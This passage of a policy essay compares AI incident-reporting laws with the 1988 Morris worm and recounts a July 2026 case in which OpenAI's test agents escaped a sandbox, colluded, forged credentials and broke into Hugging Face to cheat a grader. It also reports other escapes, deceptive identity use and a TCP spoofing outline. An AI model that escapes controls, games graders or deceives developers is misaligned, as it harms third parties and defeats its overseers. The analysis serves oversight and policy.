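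Unlike in 1988, an office with staff and legal powers already existed. The EU had enforceable rules for models three years and eight months after the release of ChatGPT. If it had waited for the incidents of July 2026 and worked at the same speed, it would not have had them until spring 2030.

The duty to report has worked less well. A Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal report on another security incident, known as "RubyGems". Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* adds that the law is unclear about how serious an incident must be to require a report. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that OpenAI's break-in at the AI company Hugging Face was reportable but that future break-ins may not be.

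Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these cases at all. One difficulty is that its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release. That exception makes sense if the danger begins when customers get the model, but much less sense for an agent that can leave its test environment and attack a stranger's computers. Here an early rule did lock in a wrong assumption, and the remedy is to widen the rule.

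In late November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) still described the Commission as questioning the two companies, and no fine seems to have followed. The duties had applied for almost a year when the break-ins happened and did not prevent them either.

### Which harms had already happened

Many of the high-risk rules responded to failures that had already happened. The Dutch tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare-benefit fraud, with the help of a risk-scoring program that treated foreign nationality as a warning sign. The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021, three months before the Commission proposed the Act. In 2018 Reuters reported that Amazon had abandoned an experimental hiring program because it marked down CVs that contained the word "women's". The Commission's review covered similar incidents, including ones involving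 CV scanning, facial recognition of suspects and an algorithm that flagged people on housing benefits for fraud.

Some of the bans had a weaker basis. The ban on subliminal manipulation did not respond to any well-documented case, and the ban on social scoring was based more on reports from China than on anything in Europe. These bans have probably been a small burden, since few companies wanted to do these things. The drafters' clearest omission was sexual deepfakes, which had been spreading since 2017. The 2021 proposal only required people to label deepfakes.

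The duties for the most capable models were the most speculative part of the Act. The European Commission describes systemic risks as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models, and the Act's preamble mentions help with weapons, cyberattacks, loss of human control and models that copy themselves. In December 2023, nobody had shown how most of these could happen in practice. By the end of 2026, AI agents had broken into real companies, and researchers had built an AI-driven worm that spread through a simulated network. The evidence for the danger from biological weapons still comes largely from forecasts and laboratory tests.

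The AI Act's model duties, which address speculative risks, started on time, while its high-risk rules, which address documented harms, are 12 to 16 months late. This is evidence against the idea that early rules fail mainly because they address speculative risks. The most likely reason for the difference is administrative. The model duties apply to a few large companies under one central office, which had a code of practice ready. The high-risk rules apply to companies across the economy and depend on outside standards bodies and authorities in 27 countries.

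The delay will also have effects beyond the new start dates, because high-risk systems already on the market when the rules begin are exempt until their makers change the design significantly. Another 16 months of products will therefore qualify for the exemption. Systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Under these rules, a benefits office that already uses a faulty scoring program can keep it until then, nine and a half years after the Dutch government resigned.

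## California's frontier AI law and the dispute over the internet's history

Many of the companies that must follow the EU's rules for the most capable models are based in California, where legislators took up the same problem in 2024. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed their first bill, then commissioned an expert report, and signed a weaker bill a year after the veto. The report cited the Morris worm as a reason to act early. The investor Martin Casado had already drawn nearly the opposite lesson from internet worms. Milton Mueller, an internet-governance scholar, replied that the report had its history wrong.

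### The bill that Newsom vetoed

In August 2024 the California Legislature passed *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), or SB 1047, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco. It covered models whose training took more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and cost more than $100 million. Before training one, a developer would have needed a way to shut it down promptly and a written plan for keeping it safe. The bill would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", which meant mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from causes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. An outside auditor would have checked compliance every year.

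Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller specialised ones might be as dangerous, and that it would apply strict standards to a large model even when people used it for something harmless. He also wanted better evidence, praising work on "demonstrable risks" and "specific, known risks" and refusing to settle for a solution that lacked "an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems.

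In the same message, Newsom agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur". In the terms used for the earlier cases, he seems to have wanted a known mechanism first. He didn't explain how well that mechanism would have to be demonstrated.

Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reported that Newsom would work with the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and others on a science-based analysis of where the most capable models were heading.

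### From the expert report to SB 53

Li led the work with Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) came out as a draft in March and in final form in June. The report argued that evidence should include simulations, tests and historical comparisons as well as harms that have already happened, since people can predict the damage from a nuclear weapon without watching one explode. It described the evidence of harm as well established for scams and privacy violations, and as unclear but growing for AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. Many of its recommendations therefore aimed to produce more evidence. It said companies should publish more about their models, outside researchers should be free to test them, and the government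 should collect reports of things going wrong.

They took no position on any bill. But in July 2025 Senator Scott Wiener announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* that he had rewritten another bill, SB 53, to follow their recommendations. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, a year to the day after the veto, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reports that lobbying by the technology industry had weakened the bill before it became law.

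The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), from an archive of AI laws, gives large developers four main duties.

- They must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and then follow it. The law lists the topics but leaves the standards to the company.
- With each new model they must publish a report that summarises their risk assessments and any part outsiders played in them.
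- They must send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from using their models inside the company, normally every three months.
- They must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

The law also protects employees who warn about such dangers. The SB 1047 penalties in the table come from AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024).

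| | SB 1047, vetoed 2024 | SB 53, signed 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million | Over 10^26 operations |
| Developers with the full duties | All that make such models | Those with revenue over $500 million a year |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to do it promptly | No requirement |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | No requirement |
| Releasing a model with unreasonable risk | Banned | No ban |
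| Time to report an incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in danger |
| Who can change the compute threshold | A state agency, every year | The legislature |
| Largest fine | 10 percent of the cost of training compute for a first violation that causes harm or imminent danger, then 30 percent | $1 million per violation |

For the cheapest model that SB 1047 covered, a first fine could have reached $10 million.

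SB 53's size thresholds fit awkwardly with earlier advice. Newsom had complained that SB 1047 looked only at the biggest models. Bommasani and colleagues had warned against relying on training compute alone, and against ordinary measures of company size, because a small firm can build a dangerous model. SB 53 combined both measures, keeping SB 1047's threshold for training operations and excusing smaller companies from most of the duties. The legislature acknowledged in the text that models from smaller companies might need another law later.

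Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* says that no model met the threshold and that the threshold was several orders of magnitude beyond current training runs. The second claim can't be right, because Meta's largest model of 2024 had already reached more than a third of the threshold. The threshold will also be harder to update than the EU's, because only the legislature can change the law's definitions. From January 2027, a state department must advise every year on whether they need changing.

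SB 53 defines an incident much more narrowly than SB 1047 did. SB 1047 would have required reports of near misses, including any event that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm through, for example, a model acting on its own without a user's request. SB 53 mostly requires an actual death, injury or catastrophe, and it defines a catastrophe as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in damage. It doesn't require actual harm when a model deceives its own developer to escape its controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases the risk of catastrophe.

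If a frontier model had released the Morris worm, its developer would probably have had nothing to report under California's law unless the model had also deceived the company. The worm killed nobody, and even the exaggerated estimate of $96 million in losses is less than a tenth of the law's $1 billion threshold. Bommasani and colleagues had recommended starting with a narrow definition of reportable incidents so that trivial reports would not bury the important ones, but the law's definition leaves out the event they used as their main warning.

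CalMatters noted in December 2025 that the public can't obtain the incident reports through records requests, and the state's yearly summary will not name the models. New York and Illinois have since passed their own frontier AI laws, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's. Pho's *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026) reports that SB 53 did not cover the first break-in by an AI agent in July 2026. In September Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans, which LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes as reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed.

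### Three readings of the same history

The Morris worm has become a standard comparison in debates about AI law. A 2026 Harvard Law School article opens with it, but wrongly places the infected computers on the World Wide Web, which didn't exist until 1991. In the same article, Jonathan Zittrain, a senior adviser on the California report, leaves open how far society should try to prevent AI's problems rather than respond as they appear.

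Casado was a partner at a16z, an investment firm with stakes in AI companies, when he wrote *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst* in December 2024. He argued that AI policy should depend on marginal risk, which he defined as a new class of risk that requires a fundamental change in policy. Internet worms met this test, he wrote, because they were a new kind of threat and made a country that relied heavily on computers more vulnerable than its rivals, so national security policy had to change. He argued that AI had produced nothing comparable and that the case against it still consisted of "research questions and hypotheticals". People had called OpenAI's GPT-2 too dangerous to release, but he wrote that much stronger models had since done little damage. People had also predicted that deepfakes would distort the 2024 election, but he had seen no meaningful example. He concluded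 that the rules already governing computers would be enough until researchers understood AI's marginal risk.

In Bommasani and colleagues' account, officials were slow to act on computer security. Researchers warned about insecure computers in the 1970s, but officials dealt with incidents one at a time, and the worm then exposed the problems they had left unaddressed. The vulnerabilities remained afterwards and became locked in as the network grew from a defence project into a commercial one. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that "policy windows do not remain open indefinitely" and that governments should build safety into AI's early design, including against harms that nobody has yet observed.

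Mueller reviewed the March draft for the Internet Governance Project and called this "really bad history". He argues that there was never such an opportunity, because people in the 1970s could not have known what the internet would become, and a regulator would have guessed wrong about most of its problems. He adds that early control would have protected established powers. Telephone companies would have defended their revenue, authoritarian governments would have kept out unwelcome information, and copyright owners might have blocked the free exchange of files. His example of what official planning produces is the OSI standards, which governments backed but hardly anyone used. He thinks people can usefully anticipate problems at most three or four years ahead.

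The three agree more than their tone suggests. Bommasani and colleagues also tell policymakers to focus on marginal risk, and Mueller singles out that passage for praise. But they use the term more broadly than Casado does, to mean any risk beyond what society already accepts from older technology. By Casado's definition, an AI that made break-ins ten times as common might not count as a marginal risk, because break-ins are not a new class of risk. His definition is also partly circular, because he says policy should change only when there is a marginal risk, which he defines as one that requires policy to change.

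### Checking the California report

Bommasani and colleagues wrongly call Morris's program the world's first computer worm. Shoch and Hupp had published their account of the Xerox worms in 1982, and an experimental program called Creeper had moved between computers on the Arpanet in the early 1970s. The mistake weakens their case that officials had time to act, because it leaves out evidence that engineers had already lost control of a worm and written about it. They also give the share of machines infected as 5 to 10 percent, while Spafford put it below 5 percent.

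A more important claim is that researchers had identified the internet's "systemic vulnerabilities decades earlier". The evidence is a 1976 article in *ACM Computing Surveys*, apparently a survey of operating system design by the computer scientist Theodore Linden. It appeared twelve years before the worm, and Mueller points out that two decades before the worm would be 1968, when even the Arpanet did not exist. According to Bommasani and colleagues, the article counts 339 computer crimes from 1974 with an average loss of $544,000, or about $184 million in all. Few of these can have involved a network, since the Arpanet was still tiny. The passage they quote blames "the complexity and disorganization of most existing operating systems".

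Mueller is right that the source isn't about the internet, but this supports his argument less than he thinks, because the Morris worm got in mainly through faults in the operating system and the programs supplied with it. A 1976 complaint about operating systems is closer to what went wrong in 1988 than a warning about network protocols would have been. Bommasani and colleagues could also have cited better sources, such as Metcalfe's 1973 complaint about guessable passwords and the 1984 Bell Laboratories survey. If they had, and had written "fifteen years" instead of "decades", their sentence would have been true of passwords.

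The authors had three months after Mueller's review to correct the draft. Section 6 of the final report summarises more than 60 responses, including complaints that AI companies behave better than tobacco companies did and that the historical chapter should have included cases of policy failure. The section doesn't mention the objection that nobody could have secured the early internet, and the line about "decades" remains in the report. The list of revisions includes more emphasis on building safety into early designs, the conclusion Mueller had attacked.

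Their figures for the cost of the missed opportunity are also inconsistent. They write that it costs the United States "millions of dollars annually", but in the next sentence they put consumers' losses at 0.9 to 4.1 percent of GDP, which is between $260 billion and $1.2 trillion in an economy of about $29 trillion. Neither figure measures what earlier action would have saved. Much online crime involves persuading people to hand over money or passwords, and a better operating system in 1988 would not have stopped that.

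The paper says it selects cases where regulation could have changed the outcome, but its biggest weakness is that the internet chapter doesn't identify a requirement that would have stopped the Morris worm or limited the damage. The chapter also leaves out CERT, the government's main response, and presents the prosecution of Morris as the default way of dealing with the problem.

### Flaws in programs and flaws in protocols

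Whether anyone could have secured the internet early depends on which flaws needed fixing. Three of the worm's four routes relied on weaknesses in individual computers: sendmail's debugging option, the finger program, and the readable file of scrambled passwords. The fourth, trusted-host lists, involved both the computer and the network, because a computer that used them accepted callers based on their network address. None of the four required a flaw in TCP/IP itself.

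TCP/IP did have faults. Bucknall and colleagues point to a paper by the network researcher Steve Bellovin, published soon after the worm, that describes several. The best known let an attacker impersonate a trusted computer.

1. The attacker asks the target for a connection and gives the address of a computer that the target trusts. TCP/IP has no way to check that the address is genuine.
2. The target replies to the trusted computer with a starting number, which the caller must send back to open the connection.
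3. The attacker never sees this reply, but Berkeley's software chose its numbers in a predictable sequence, so the attacker can guess the right one. (The attacker also has to keep the trusted computer too busy to reject a connection it never requested.)
4. The target accepts the connection and carries out the attacker's commands without asking for a password.

Robert Morris had himself described the predictable numbers in a Bell Laboratories report in 1985, though his worm didn't use them.

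Any manufacturer could make the numbers harder to guess without waiting for others. Proving who sent a message is harder because the machines at both ends have to support the same method, and a company that adopts it first pays for it but gains little until others follow. Bucknall and colleagues trace how slowly such changes spread even after the technology worked. Web encryption, one of the faster ones, took about two decades.

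- IPv6, the successor to the internet's addressing system, became a standard in 1998 and still serves only about half of users. Its main purpose is to supply more addresses, so it is an example of slow replacement more than of slow security.
- DNSSEC, introduced in 2005, lets a computer check that the numerical address it receives for a web name is genuine. Adoption is still below 10 percent.
- RPKI helps networks detect false claims about which network an address belongs to, and has only recently reached half of its possible coverage.

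This supports the California report's main idea much better than the worm does. A weak protocol that everyone uses can survive for decades after engineers have written a better one. That doesn't mean officials could have required the better one at the start. Engineers finished DNSSEC more than twenty years after DNS, the system it protects, so nobody in 1983 could have ordered a network to install it.

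### What the government could have done in 1988

Mueller places the supposed opportunity around 1975, and his argument is plainly right for that date. The standards for TCP/IP were six years away, and the Bell telephone monopoly was still in place. His argument is weaker for the period between the worm and the network's commercial growth in the 1990s, which is when the final report seems to place the opportunity.

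The federal government had a lot of influence over the early internet, and in 1983 ARPA used it to make every Arpanet site change protocols. In 1988 agencies could have used the same power to require sites, as a condition of staying connected, to hide their password files, refuse obvious passwords, switch off testing features and buy only from manufacturers that supplied patches promptly. The agencies would not have needed to imagine smartphones to write these conditions, because each condition dealt with a weakness that engineers already knew about. The conditions would even have met Mueller's own limit, since the Bell Laboratories survey of passwords came out four years before the worm.

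The conditions would have blocked most of the ways the worm spread, and might have spared later users some similar problems with factory passwords. But they would not have secured the internet. Code Red and Slammer exploited programming mistakes in Microsoft products of the next decade. Proving who sent a message requires cryptography, and the US government restricted exports of strong encryption until 2000.

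That history supports Mueller's fear that early control would have served whoever already had power, including the security agencies, which he does not list. But he is arguing against central authority over a technology's whole development. A short list of conditions for connecting to a publicly funded network would not have given the telephone companies a veto.

David Clark's recollections show how much a 1988 rule would still have missed. He told Woods that the internet's designers never fully solved the problem of identity, and that an e-mail address remains easy to fake. He had expected hackers, but he and his colleagues did not appreciate how companies with great market power could manipulate their users until large centralised applications appeared. In 1995 an economist friend told him that he had "screwed up the money routing protocols". When Clark answered that he hadn't designed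 any, the friend replied that this was the point. Companies such as Facebook later worked out how to route the money and built huge businesses on it. Clark still thinks the internet's benefits have outweighed its harms.

Bommasani and colleagues cite a 2002 study of the many groups with a stake in the internet just before they write that the flaws had become locked in. They don't name Clark in the text, but the study appears to be a paper he wrote with three colleagues. Its best-known advice was that designers should leave room for conflicting interests to reach different outcomes in different places, which is closer to Mueller's view than to a call for early rules.

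The argument about early design applies most directly to the protocols that connect AI agents to other software. The leading one is MCP, released by Anthropic in November 2024, which lets an agent use tools such as e-mail or a database. Bucknall and colleagues report that it had more than 70,000 possible servers after about 15 months, while the internet took about two decades to reach a similar number of hosts. Old mistakes are already getting harder to correct. In April 2026, OX Security showed that MCP's official software could pass a command from a settings file to the operating system without checking it. One proposed fix would have stopped every existing server of that type from starting. Anthropic replied that the settings were supposed to be trustworthy and that application developers were responsible for safeguards.

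SB 53 requires companies to disclose how they manage risks but leaves the design of models and protocols to them. The history in the California report therefore supports rules on design, which California has not adopted. The simpler case for SB 53 is that officials can't judge risks that only the companies can see, and this argument doesn't depend on the Morris worm. Mueller accepts part of it. He welcomed the report's support for independent research, including legal protection for people who test AI models.

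### Casado's premise after 2026

Casado cites worms as a threat that justified a new approach. Even if worms were a new class of risk, the United States went thirty years after 1988 without passing a general law on the products they infected.

His rule is also less strict than it sounds, because he asks for "real, thorough research on marginal risk", which a good laboratory demonstration could provide.

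When Casado published his article, the premise that AI had shown no comparable risk was reasonable. Six months later, Bommasani and colleagues still described the evidence on AI-enabled hacking as unclear, and in December 2025 CalMatters wrote that cases of an operator losing control were "largely considered hypothetical". Casado had been overconfident before, though. In *Written Statement of Martin Casado* (2023), he wrongly told a Senate forum that recent advances had solved the problem of explaining how AI models reach their conclusions.

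The premise failed for cyberattacks in 2026, about a year and a half after he wrote. AI agents broke into real organisations during tests, an AI-driven worm spread through a simulated network, and unreleased models found weaknesses in encryption in everyday use. The premise has held up better for biological weapons, and Casado's point about the 2024 election counts against people who were sure of the opposite.

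The main American hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, was written with human intruders in mind, and in Morris's case the appeals court held that the government had to prove he intended the access. When an engineer starts a test and the agent breaks into a stranger's computer against everyone's wishes, it is hard to say who intended the access. The victim might still sue the developer for carelessness, but a criminal prosecution would be much harder. Casado could reply that hacking is an old class of risk that existing law covers, but he also said that a gap of this kind in existing rules would justify new ones.

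## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026 and the official response

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left an isolated environment without being told to and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. California, New York and Illinois had already passed laws that require developers to report serious AI incidents, so the intrusion tested those laws. It also prompted a federal response, whose speed we can compare with that of the response in 1988.

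### From 9 July to 21 July

OpenAI used ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks based on flaws in real programs, to test how well its models could turn software flaws into working attacks. It ran the models without the full safeguards of its public products. There were 198 tasks that none of its models had ever solved, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Agents that got stuck looked for answers on other companies' computers. They also passed messages to one another, although OpenAI had meant them to work separately. Most of them already had an answer that would have passed, but they kept going because they wrongly believed the grader would check how they had found it.

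Dubach, working from Hugging Face's own report, gives the dates of the attack, and OpenAI gives those of its discovery.

- On 9 July the agents began their campaign outside OpenAI.
- On 11 July they entered Hugging Face's production systems.
- On 13 July Hugging Face cut off their access.
- On 16 July Hugging Face announced the intrusion. It knew that an AI agent was responsible, but the model was "still not known", in the words that Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, quotes.
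- On 19 July a security alert at OpenAI flagged unusual activity on the company's own network.
- On 20 July OpenAI's investigators connected that activity to Hugging Face. The company told Hugging Face and the public the next day.

OpenAI therefore received its first alert eight days after its agents entered Hugging Face, and the alert was about a break-in to OpenAI's own research network. After Hugging Face shut them out, the agents had spent six days working their way into that network, where they gained full control of one group of computers.

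The known harm is small. According to Elastic Security Labs, the only customer content the agents reached at Hugging Face was solutions to ExploitGym and a related test, in five datasets. The agents also obtained some private data and passwords to internal systems, including the company's messaging platform. Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that OpenAI's models got into four accounts on four public services. Nobody seems to have published an estimate of the cost.

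Part of that cost was the work of finding out what had happened. Hugging Face's records contained about 17,600 actions by the agents, most of which had failed. Its staff first tried to fight the attack with Anthropic's models, but the models' safeguards against hacking blocked much of the work, so the staff switched to an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The safeguards had hindered a victim of hacking, much as the approval rules for medical devices had discouraged hospitals from cleaning infected scanners in 2009.

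Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed that summer that their models had also escaped from tests and hacked real organisations (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*). Many researchers at AI companies told reporters that there might have been hundreds or even thousands of such escapes, though nobody has a count. In 10 of 122 test runs at Britain's AI Security Institute, agents built on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models took unauthorised actions on the public internet. One agent invented online identities and tried to persuade a volunteer programmer to accept malicious code, which the programmer rejected.

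### Warnings from May

Toner (2026), a former member of OpenAI's board, calls it an open secret among AI developers that they had long expected an incident like this and did not know how to prevent it. The underlying behaviour was reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend. Researchers had described it in simple game-playing programs a decade earlier, and a few months before the intrusion, the nonprofit evaluator METR reported that AI models routinely tried to cheat on its hardest tests. By the grades of evidence used for the earlier cases, cheating was well demonstrated, and breaking into another company in order to cheat was at least close to a known mechanism.

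OpenAI had much more specific warnings. In late May one of its teams saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents and reaching the internet when it should not have been able to. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed a shared internal service. The security team opened an investigation the next day, closed the route it had found and rebuilt the service. OpenAI then resumed its hacking tests, and by 8 July the agents were back on the internet. The people running the repair had not understood the importance of what their colleagues saw in May.

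These were near misses, and the earlier one came more than six weeks before the agents entered Hugging Face. OpenAI concedes that it should have responded sooner to some of the early signals. It also had software that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but was not running it on this test. The company calculates that the current version of this software would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This probably slightly overstates what the software could have done at the time, because OpenAI has since improved it using lessons from the intrusion.

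### The comparison with 1988

On 5 August Rob Joyce, a former director of cybersecurity at the NSA, told the Black Hat security conference that he had to go back to the Morris worm to find an equivalent. Nextgov's *Hugging Face AI breach is 'most consequential hack' since Morris Worm* (2026) makes clear that he meant how the event would change people's thinking, not how much damage it did. Joyce had expected language models mainly to help criminals write convincing e-mails and fake images. "And boy, was I wrong," he said. He has a relevant interest, since Aspen Security Forum's *Rob Joyce* lists work for OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, though it is hard to see why the company would want this comparison.

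Joyce also concluded that organisations should now install patches on internet-facing devices as soon as the manufacturer issues them, without testing them first, and accept a higher risk of outages like CrowdStrike's. That is reasonable only if manufacturers do the testing their customers skip, for instance through staged releases.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) turns the comparison into a policy argument. The title borrows a phrase from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued in 1984 that complex technologies will have accidents however well people run them. The essay argues that if accidents are inevitable, society should prefer those that do little damage and can be explained. The 1988 worm was a domestic accident that experts could analyze, and it led the government to found CERT. The essay says the messages that OpenAI's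 agents left for one another deserve the same study. It also says work on an incident response network for AI agents should start now, because such a network takes many years to build. It argues that if legislators instead ban whole categories of experiments, they may stifle progress without making anyone safer.

The advice about response capacity is good, but "normal accident" is a poor description of this intrusion. Perrow meant failures that even flawless management could not prevent, whereas OpenAI had left its monitoring off and had not acted on a warning from May. Perrow also thought that some technologies might need to be redesigned or abandoned, as the essay acknowledges. People can learn from an accident only if they hear about it. OpenAI chose to publish its account, and the research groups METR and Redwood Research published an independent investigation on the same day. If a company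 kept such an accident quiet, others might learn nothing from it, so the case for studying accidents is partly a case for requiring companies to report them.

The comparison with 1988 breaks down because Hugging Face could not examine what had attacked it. The Morris worm left a copy of itself on every machine it infected, so programmers at Berkeley and MIT could take it apart and write repairs without knowing who had released it. Hugging Face had only traces of the agents, which were running on OpenAI's computers, where nobody else could study them or switch them off. Hugging Face did not know whose computers those were. It protected itself by cutting off access, but the agents carried on elsewhere.

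A team like CERT could still have helped. Few companies could have been running such agents in July 2026, and a team with a contact at each could have asked them all on 13 July to check their logs. OpenAI named itself five days after Hugging Face's announcement, so the essay is wrong to say that the truth emerged weeks later at a conference.

The worm was also easier to block. It had four ways in, and a site that closed all four was safe from it. The agents tried thousands of things and changed their approach when something failed, so OpenAI's repairs of early July held for only a few days. The worm was far worse in scale, however.

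### One definition in three states

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) examines whether any state law required OpenAI to report the intrusion. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all define a "critical safety incident" in the same words. Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm. They do not apply because nobody was hurt at Hugging Face and the damage was far from catastrophic.

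The remaining category covers a model that deceives its own developer. An event has to meet every part of it.

- **The model used deceptive techniques against the developer to get around its controls or monitoring.** The agents did bypass OpenAI's restrictions to cheat on its test. But they may simply have used every means available, and in July nobody outside the company knew whether they had tried to hide it.
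- **This happened outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour.** Arnold and Llerena think the intrusion arguably qualifies. OpenAI was testing hacking skills in a closed environment, and apparently had not planned for an attack on a real company.
- **The event showed a materially increased risk of catastrophe.** They consider this the hardest part to meet. The financial harm was limited, and almost any improvement in a model's abilities raises the risk a little.

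They conclude that the laws arguably did not cover the event, and certainly would not cover all events like it. Their main criticism is that, under the definition, a company only has to report an event once it knows whether a model was deceptive and how dangerous that was, although reports are meant to help officials find this out.

Later events support them. OpenAI's account of 26 August disclosed that the agents had forged administrators' credentials on one of its internal systems, which looks much more like deception than anything public in July. The company also called the intrusion a "warning shot" and wrote of a possible loss of control. Both make it easier to argue that the law applied. But California allows 15 days for a report, and that period ended on 3 August, counting from the alert of 19 July. OpenAI's staff presumably knew some of this earlier, but outsiders could not have made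 the argument until more than three weeks after the deadline.

A report would have contained little in any case, since the laws require not much more than the date and a short summary. Arnold and Llerena list what officials would need to know, including how hard the test environment was to escape, how long OpenAI took to notice and whether anything similar had happened before. OpenAI answered most of these questions in its August account, but no state could have compelled the company to write it. Members of Congress had asked OpenAI for more information in a letter of 10 August.

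The proposed remedy is to make companies report any event that would change what officials believe about the risks, such as unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced hacking or biological skills, or a security failure. Deception or loss of control would be enough to require a report, but a report would no longer depend on either. The rules would also cover models that a company uses only internally, and an agency could adjust the definition of a reportable event. To limit the burden, companies could send a brief notice during an emergency and the details later, and could report minor events together at regular intervals.

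One could argue that the intrusion vindicates people who would rather wait to regulate AI. Legislators had imagined a scheming model or a mass disaster, but the intrusion involved a group of agents stealing test answers. A law written in August 2026 would surely have covered that.

The history of the California law makes this less convincing. The vetoed SB 1047 would have covered near misses, including some cases of a model acting on its own. Lawyers could have argued over its conditions too, but its drafters had anticipated roughly the right kind of event two years ahead. The legislature then passed a narrower law. So the gap came from a decision to require fewer reports, made for a respectable reason, and not from an inability to foresee what might go wrong.

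The mistake has also done fairly little harm so far. OpenAI disclosed its role within two days of its first alert, so a duty to report would hardly have sped that up. But if OpenAI had been obliged in May to report unauthorised internet access within 15 days, somebody there would have had to decide whether the team's observation counted, and the warning might have reached the people who later ran the July repair. A legislature can widen the definition without making anyone rebuild anything, whereas correcting the OSI mandate and export-grade encryption meant rebuilding systems.

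### Bills, an accord and ten practices

Much of the federal response began before the intrusion. On 14 May NIST held a workshop on reporting and responding to AI incidents and published the slides as *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). In late June Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act, which would require developers to report safety incidents involving their models.

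Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Moran and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* reports that developers of the most powerful systems would have to report incidents, preserve the records that investigators need, and be able to shut their systems down immediately. *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers* (Rozen, 2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security could intervene in a "loss-of-control scenario", which the bill defines as a model carrying out a risky action that its developer did not intend.

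The FRONTIER Act appeared the same day, 23 July. Its sponsors include Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. They want uniform national rules on transparency, outside audits, incident reporting and catastrophic risk assessments, with heavier duties for larger developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). They took the bill from their broader draft proposal of 4 June, which would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

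None of the three bills seems to have reached a vote in the full House. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee had reached the floor. In the Senate, John Kennedy of Louisiana planned a kill switch bill of his own, and Bernie Sanders had a bill to ban artificial superintelligence. *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that members of both parties expected nothing to pass soon, although the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had just called for the industry to slow down. Senator Mark Warner of Virginia said, "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment," and the intrusion apparently had not been enough to make Congress act.

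The White House went further, but without a statute. On 29 September companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI.) On 3 December Reuters reported, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

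On 16 October, NIST, NSA and CISA published the year's most specific document, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). It contains ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test highly capable agents, and two definitions that the state laws lack.

A control incident happens when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break the limits or safeguards its operator has set, whether or not anyone outside the company is affected. It does not count if an attacker tricked the agent into misbehaving, because somebody did instruct it. A control near miss is an event that stopped short of a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. The agencies distinguish both from an ordinary cybersecurity incident, in which a computer system is the target, because the AI system is the source of a control incident.

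The intrusion plainly fits this definition, which doesn't require proof of deception, injury or a risk of catastrophe. The events of late May probably fit too, since an agent had already got past OpenAI's controls by reaching the internet. That made them an incident for OpenAI, although they were only a near miss for Hugging Face. Under the agencies' scheme, a developer that saw an agent do this would treat it as a failure of its own controls, without waiting to learn whether anyone outside the company had been harmed.

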